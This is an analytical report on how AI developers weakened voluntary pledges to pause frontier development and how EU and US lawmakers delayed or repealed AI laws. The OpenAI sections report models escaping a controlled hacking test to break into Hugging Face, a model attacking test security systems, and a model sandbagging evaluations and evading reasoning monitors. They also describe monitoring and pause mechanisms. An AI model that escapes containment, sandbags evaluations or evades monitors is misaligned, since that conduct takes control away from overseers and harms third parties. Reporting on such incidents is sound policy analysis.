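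Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether Anthropic broke promises and whether it benefited from people's reactions to them. The second question matters even if the policy's text allowed for every exception, because a company that recruits safety researchers with a promise still has them and their work after it withdraws the promise.

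One defender of the policy argued that it had always relied on governments turning voluntary commitments into regulation. Since that now looked very unlikely, the defender said, it made sense to concentrate on transparency. Critics answered that Anthropic was itself involved in the politics. If competition was forcing it to abandon a safeguard, they said, it should be telling the public loudly that a coordinated pause was possible and desirable. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company did call for a way to slow or pause AI development collectively.

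Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the clause and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the clause and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the clause and explain why. They preferred the third option to leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. They valued the Risk Reports, especially because no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models so systematically.

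They still thought dropping the clause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Admitting a high risk in a published report and justifying the decision to go ahead will not provoke the same reaction. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and by July 2026 three other leading developers had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

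Based on Williams and Freund's suggestions, Anthropic had a fourth option. It could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Such promises would cost far less than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic could keep them whatever its competitors did.

### After the rewrite

Anthropic has not restored the pause clause. It revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and on December 2 it still listed version 3.4, of July 8, as current. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 let Anthropic show the complete Risk Report to as few as 200 employees, rather than to all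 staff with ordinary security clearance, as previously required.

Anthropic also rewrote the research threshold twice, in April and July, and admitted that it was hard to define. The main test is now whether AI is doubling the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, if AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The new rate must be at least double both the fastest sustained rate ever seen without much help from AI and the rate one would now expect without that help. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before.

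Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

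On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the statement in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, but found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

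The declaration fits Anthropic's argument about incentives. Once crossing a threshold no longer required a pause, the company declared that it had crossed one, and it did so early, based on a forecast. But its models had also improved a great deal since February, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such developments.

Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to its own list of measures, including ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and outside review of its reports. It did not automatically require a delay. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

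Twenty days later, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic might extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. The policy gave nobody grounds to demand them and has no criteria for when they should end.

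In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argues that the industry must slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but only a change in the company's own beliefs would trigger it.

Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It also plans to make a more formal promise by publishing a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

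### Distance, competition or cost

The promises that Anthropic kept and withdrew differed in almost every way that might matter:

| | Level-three safeguards | Safeguards for higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in 2023 | One or two years | Unknown |
| Cost when due | Reasonable, according to Anthropic | Possibly beyond any single company |
| How specific | Defined in detail | Largely undefined |
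| Outcome | In place in May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Withdrawn in February 2026, before they came due |

The far promises were also the expensive and vague ones, so the pattern alone can't show that distance caused the difference.

Anthropic changed its promise partly because it learned how much work the level-three safeguards took when it built them. RAND also concluded that its highest grade of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic says it already suspected in 2023 that it could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It mainly learned that governments were not going to provide the help its original promise had implicitly depended on.

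Competition can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic had strong competitors in 2023, when it allowed itself only a narrow exception, and in 2025, when it adopted level three. Competition seems to have mattered when keeping a promise would make the company lose its position. The later steps fit this, since Anthropic accepted a delay of six weeks and a wait of 14 days alone, but asked for a law before anyone had to wait for 60 to 90 days. Its shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay, so a short pause need not frighten investors, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a long one.

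Distance in time best explains why Anthropic made the larger promise. Anthropic knew that the safeguard might be impossible and promised it anyway, much as Trope and Liberman describe people knowing that a distant task is hard but giving the difficulty little weight. A company asked to provide the same security within six months would have had to say how. The timing of the retreat also fits this explanation, because Anthropic withdrew when it could barely rule out that its models had reached the next threshold. A company that had never intended to keep the promise might have withdrawn at the same time, but it would have had little reason to accept level three on uncertain evidence.

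Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits Trope and Liberman's account less well. If people learn little from finding that a distant promise was hard to keep, we would expect Anthropic to have replaced its old promises with equally ambitious new ones. Instead it promised to maintain what it already had, set itself goals that were mostly due within a year or so, and left the hardest safeguards as recommendations for everyone.

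## Pause clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and each included some promise to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later added exceptions that depend on their competitors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

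### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's first pause clause appeared in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023). The framework rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and said that only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further". If OpenAI forecast that a model would become critical, it had to have enough safeguards ready by then to bring the rating back down. Until those safeguards were ready, only work that made the model safer could continue. OpenAI said a pause might be necessary as a last resort.

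In one of OpenAI's examples of how a pause might happen, staff forecast that a model in training will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops developing the model until safeguards are in place, and an outside auditor checks them before the model can reach that level.

OpenAI rewrote the clause in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The instruction is blunter than before, but a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so specifying safeguards would not be enough to comply with the whole document.

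One change made the promise stricter. In 2023, a model counted as critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025 it has been enough to do so in many well-defended, important systems. A model that could break into most power companies but not into every program ever written would pass the newer test and fail the older one. (In both versions, a model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.)

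The 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

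OpenAI made these changes about 16 months before it suspected that any of its models had Critical abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. The lower threshold, High, was much closer, and OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching it in biology. OpenAI therefore gave itself an exception to its most demanding promise while the need to keep it still looked remote, as Anthropic had done six months earlier.

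### Google DeepMind's alternative to a hold

Google DeepMind never promised an unconditional pause. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out a plan to test models each time their effective compute, a combined measure of size, data and efficiency, grew sixfold. The tests were supposed to warn the company one interval before a model reached a dangerous level of capability. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols".

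Google's example of an additional protocol was a more precise test. Google could therefore respond to a worrying result by designing a better test while it continued training, as long as it made sure the model did not cross the real threshold without protection. That may be sensible when the first test is crude, but it means Google could keep its commitment without ever pausing training.

Google DeepMind has published three more versions, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The risk management section of the latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), instead lists the conditions under which a dangerous model counts as acceptable for "further development or deployment". A model that failed to meet them would presumably have to wait, but Google does not state this.

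Several of the conditions depend on what other companies do. When Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it can consider whether similar public models have few safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what others give similar models. It can release a model's weights openly if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Like Anthropic, Google argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them.

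Google's exception is looser than OpenAI's. Suppose both companies recommend security at level four on a five-point scale, and a competitor protects a similar model only at level two. Google could decide that level two was adequate, because it only has to match the competitor. OpenAI would have to stay above level two and tell the public that it was lowering its standard. If two companies followed Google's rule, each could justify level two by pointing to the other, and neither would have to return to level four.

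Google requires safeguards against misbehaviour before it publicly releases a model that could greatly speed up AI research, or uses one internally in high-risk ways. It can keep training such a model without those safeguards as long as it judges the weights secure enough.

The 2026 version is stricter in other ways. It added "Tracked Capability Levels", which bring in safeguards earlier than the original thresholds did. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company. It also notes that this was the only version Google published without a press release.

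In 2024 Google planned to have its framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". By 2026 it warned that it might not choose a model's specific safeguards until the model reached the threshold. The framework lists thresholds but not test results, so readers can't tell from it how close Google's models were to them when the company loosened its terms.

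### Meta's test of uniqueness

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the listed catastrophes if no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" has much the same effect as a competitor clause. Meta doesn't have to stop if another company's model already gives terrorists the same help, because Meta's model would then not uniquely enable the attack.

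In December 2025, METR counted Meta among the six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta among companies that had weakened or abandoned their promises. Meta may have changed its terms in the first half of 2026, or the institute may have interpreted them more strictly than METR did.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

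The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of conditions about competitors. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on AI. The reviewers, seven outside experts, graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators.

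Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company scored above a C− for preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, so the reviewers had only public evidence for the other four. Axios also points out that several reviewers are well-known advocates who share the institute's worries. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights.

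These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement, but readers can check the finding about pauses against what the companies wrote. "Voided" fits Anthropic, which removed its pause clause. "Weakened" fits OpenAI, although it kept an explicit order to halt and made its cybersecurity threshold easier to reach. Google also added conditions, but it had less to weaken because it had always allowed itself an alternative to stopping. Meta's original promise had a similar limit. The index is right that the promises became weaker, but it makes some of the original ones sound firmer than they were.

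The institute also asks who inside each company can order a halt. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises the company's leaders, who can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. The institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. A precise pause clause will not help much if the people who would have to announce a delayed product also decide whether the clause applies.

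The reviewers considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so they could not take account of what OpenAI did next.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Four OpenAI documents from 2026 describe the company's response: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

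| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped, restarted or released |
|---|---|
| July, immediately after the break-in | Stopped running its leading models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one |
| Between the break-in and August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
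| August 7 | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many other Astra jobs |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI kept some development going. It continued smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls, and prioritized safety research when moving work to the new, more secure systems. The two-week pause was only part of the slowdown, since some jobs restarted within days and others waited more than a month.

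Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September. Documents from the time place the training pause in July and August, so Altman and Brockman may have meant a separate decision. In late September, OpenAI chose not to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

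OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not publish a figure for the whole pause, but it did give one for its new monitoring system, which checks models' reasoning and actions as they work. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, whereas monitoring requires extra computing power for as long as the models run.

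The monitoring system also has its own small pause clause. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the research, safety and security teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to predict when the alarm will sound. Once it does, staff have to justify continuing, whereas under most pause promises they would have to justify stopping.

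### Why OpenAI started again

OpenAI itself decided to restart its largest run, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It had promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing Astra, but it gave none of them the power to keep the run on hold.

OpenAI relied partly on a test that imitated the Hugging Face incident when it released Astra. Researchers gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

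A score of zero is reassuring but doesn't establish that the true failure rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 300 perfect results, it could still be 1%, which could matter a great deal for a model that runs millions of tasks. A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its report to warn that the lack of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

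OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI had tightened its monitoring as one of its conditions for going ahead, and then released Astra, which was better at escaping that monitoring. The company took the trend seriously but gave more weight to evidence that Astra was less likely to break rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

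### Whether the framework required a pause

News reports gave different causes for the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked OpenAI's new safety practices to Astra's potentially critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical only after the two-week pause. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On August 18 it wrote that Astra "may" meet the threshold. On September 1, after the large training run had restarted, it stated that Astra met the threshold. By then the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

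The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not done this when it wrote the requirement in 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still rewriting the framework. A strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until the new standard was ready, but it paused only the work that failed its new controls.

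OpenAI could answer that the controls it introduced in August were the missing standard. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or get anyone else to approve it, so the halt could end as soon as OpenAI decided what was enough. In the system card, OpenAI says that the framework requires safeguards for internal use of Astra, and that it paused work that lacked them until it complied. This suggests that the framework led to the August 7 restrictions.

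The framework did not require the two-week training pause. It calls for OpenAI to review its safeguards if they are not working as expected, but contains nothing about stopping training after an accident. Astra was also not involved in the break-in.

The framework's rules for lower-risk models may have been more relevant. Since 2025, OpenAI had promised to have safeguards against misbehaviour when it used any model with High hacking abilities internally on a large scale. It had treated a model as High since February 2026. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but its monitoring did not cover every test in which models used tools. The framework does not specify whether a test counts as internal use, so it is unclear whether this gap broke the promise.

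### The break-in or the promise

The order of events suggests that the break-in was the main cause of the training pause. OpenAI stopped risky research jobs immediately after the break-in and said in September that the two-week pause was meant to strengthen its training systems. The slowdown also began before anyone at OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

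Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the new measures were not simply a response to the Hugging Face accident. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if models' abilities outpaced safety work. Astra's results did lead to restrictions that the accident alone had not produced, including monitoring whenever Astra used tools and the company's strictest security for work with the model.

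The 2023 version of the framework put a Preparedness team in charge of testing for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July, the month of the break-in, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the promise shortly before the promise was needed.

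OpenAI would probably have restricted its work on Astra in August even without the break-in, because the framework gave it a threshold and a reason to act. It is harder to see why it would also have paused training on other models for two weeks. The break-in would probably have led to that pause even if the framework hadn't existed, since OpenAI's systems had just failed in public and other leading models might escape the same way. The pause is therefore better evidence of how a company responds to an accident than of whether it keeps a promise made three years earlier.

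OpenAI's delay still counts against the argument that competition keeps any company from stopping alone, because its closest competitor, Anthropic, continued while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in its August and September posts on Astra, although Anthropic had decided not to pause. Axios reports that Anthropic said on August 14 that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

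However, OpenAI could see that the delay would be short, because it controlled the conditions for restarting and knew which security problems it had to fix. The original promise might have required it to stop until someone solved a problem that nobody understood. A company willing to pause for two weeks might not be willing to pause for two years, even with the same danger and the same competitors.

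### Calls for a joint slowdown

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, others in the industry were also pressing for slower work on autonomous AI so that safety research could catch up, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). But the leaders of the main laboratories had mostly said they would support a slowdown only if competitors joined in and let others verify it.

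Such conditions can make a pause possible but not always stable. Suppose two companies each gain nothing if both continue and 3 units if both pause, because the world becomes safer. A company that pauses alone loses 9, mostly because its competitor takes the lead. If a company would gain only 2 by continuing while the other paused, each would prefer to keep a joint pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If it would gain 5, each would prefer to cheat, and the companies would need inspectors and penalties as well as an agreement.

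American antitrust law makes it riskier for the companies even to discuss an agreement. A company can generally slow down by itself, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be acting illegally. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

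The plaintiffs have a difficult case because several leaders can publicly support the same policy without agreeing to anything. But the suit may discourage companies from negotiating the details that their conditions require, such as when to stop and how to check compliance. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

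A company can also use the legal risk as an excuse. If it promises to pause only when its competitors do, and its lawyers advise against talking to those competitors, it can go on supporting a pause without ever having to begin one. OpenAI's decisions in July and August needed no exemption, since it made them alone. A law that made every developer wait would also avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

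## Laws with delayed start dates in Europe and the United States

Laws bind companies in a way that voluntary pledges don't, but legislators can postpone or repeal a law before it takes effect. In 2024 the European Union and Colorado both adopted broad AI laws whose main requirements would not apply for well over a year. By August 2026 the EU had postponed the most demanding part of its law, and Colorado had repealed its law without applying it. California's governor signed a narrower law in September 2025, and it took effect three months later.

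### One European law with several start dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest fall on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, or because it helps keep a regulated product safe, such as a medical device or a lift. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed several of them.

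| Duty or power | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to ensure that staff understand AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026, for those already on sale |
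| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many tasks. Their developers must document how the models work, and the developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025, a month before these rules were due to start, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay both these rules and the high-risk duties by two years. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose rules started on time. A code of practice explaining how to follow them had appeared only three weeks earlier, more than two months late.

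For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking the rules. It gained that power on August 2, 2026, as planned. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that the omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems but not this one.

### How the high-risk duties moved

By November 2025 the Commission had changed its position and proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as the latest possible dates. This would have turned a dated commitment into an if-then commitment with a deadline. The European Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the condition and kept the two dates. The final law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

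Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, so the vote was not only about the delay. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that one of Parliament's negotiators called this ban a key part of Parliament's mandate.

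In the omnibus, legislators cited late standards, the slow creation of national authorities, and higher compliance costs than they had expected as reasons for the delay. The standards matter because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, setting a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after the duties were originally due to begin.

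Late standards can't be the whole explanation. A company may comply without them, although it then has to work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the rules for those models started on time. The missing national authorities were probably a bigger obstacle, because national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

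The Commission estimated the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). That amount would be minor for a bank but might matter to a start-up, and a company with 50 such systems could pay about €2 million. The delay gives companies more time to find the money but does not reduce the cost.

The delay was also part of a wider campaign to reduce regulation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes ten simplification packages that the Commission had proposed since February 2025, in fields from farming to defence. The EU's priorities had therefore changed since 2024, so the delay is not a clean example of a preference reversal, in which only the time left before the law takes effect changes.

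More than 100 civil society groups objected in November 2025 that the Commission's wider digital package would weaken people's rights. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), by contrast, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and "only bought (itself) more time".

The delay will also exempt more systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it does not have to comply until it significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years. Under the original timetable, that program would have had to comply from its first sale. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

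### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophes. It required companies that developed or used high-risk AI to guard against illegal discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite having "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect, which was then about 20 months away. The distant date probably made the law easier to sign, because it left time for a rewrite.

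The law firms Lowenstein Sandler and Faegre Drinker (2026) give the main dates:

| Date | Event | Start date afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the law | February 2026 |
| August 2025 | The legislature postpones it | June 30, 2026 |
| April 27, 2026 | A federal judge temporarily bars Colorado from enforcing it | June 30, 2026 |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a narrower replacement | January 1, 2027 |

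In May 2025, Polis, the state's attorney general and others asked for a delay until January 2027. Legislators did not agree, and attempts to amend the law also failed, but that August they accepted the shorter delay. Technology companies had opposed the law from early on. Many said it would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department intervened, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* reports.

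The replacement law requires companies to give people information and certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the law removes the duty of care to avoid discrimination, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that companies no longer need risk-management programmes or impact assessments. Older laws against discrimination still apply.

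Even the new date is uncertain. xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and the attorney general has to write detailed rules before enforcing the law.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own. EU negotiators reached that agreement a week before Polis signed the replacement, so it can't have caused the rewrite, but it gave Colorado's legislators a prominent example of another government delaying its AI rules.

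### Laws that started sooner

Companies had 94 days to prepare for California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

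SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable but leaves most of the promises in it to the company. A developer can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The cheap-talk account predicts this timing, but a $1 million penalty is tiny compared with what a pause would cost, so the penalty is unlikely to have been the main reason for the withdrawal. And OpenAI had added its competitor clause months before Newsom signed the law.

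New York's RAISE Act has a longer delay. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes its main terms. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so people outside the government may never see them. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

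### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour in models with high hacking ability. OpenAI had classed its new model GPT-5.3-Codex as having high hacking ability but, according to the Midas Project, released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had clarified the meaning in a safety report released with the model.

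This dispute shows that a vague promise can stay vague after it becomes law. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and published its interpretation on the day it mattered. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general decided to sue.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap in SB 53, whose disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

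OpenAI's request for a binding rule is modest evidence of sincerity. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, and it was already tightening its own controls. A law would also put the same burden on its competitors. Still, OpenAI asked for a duty that could apply to its next training run, so a distant start date did not make the request easier.

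California sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and ignored signs that its models had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims.

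The older law sets a lower penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, though the court might count violations differently. Without needing a new AI law, California is also seeking orders that would change OpenAI's practices and require the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. These orders could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

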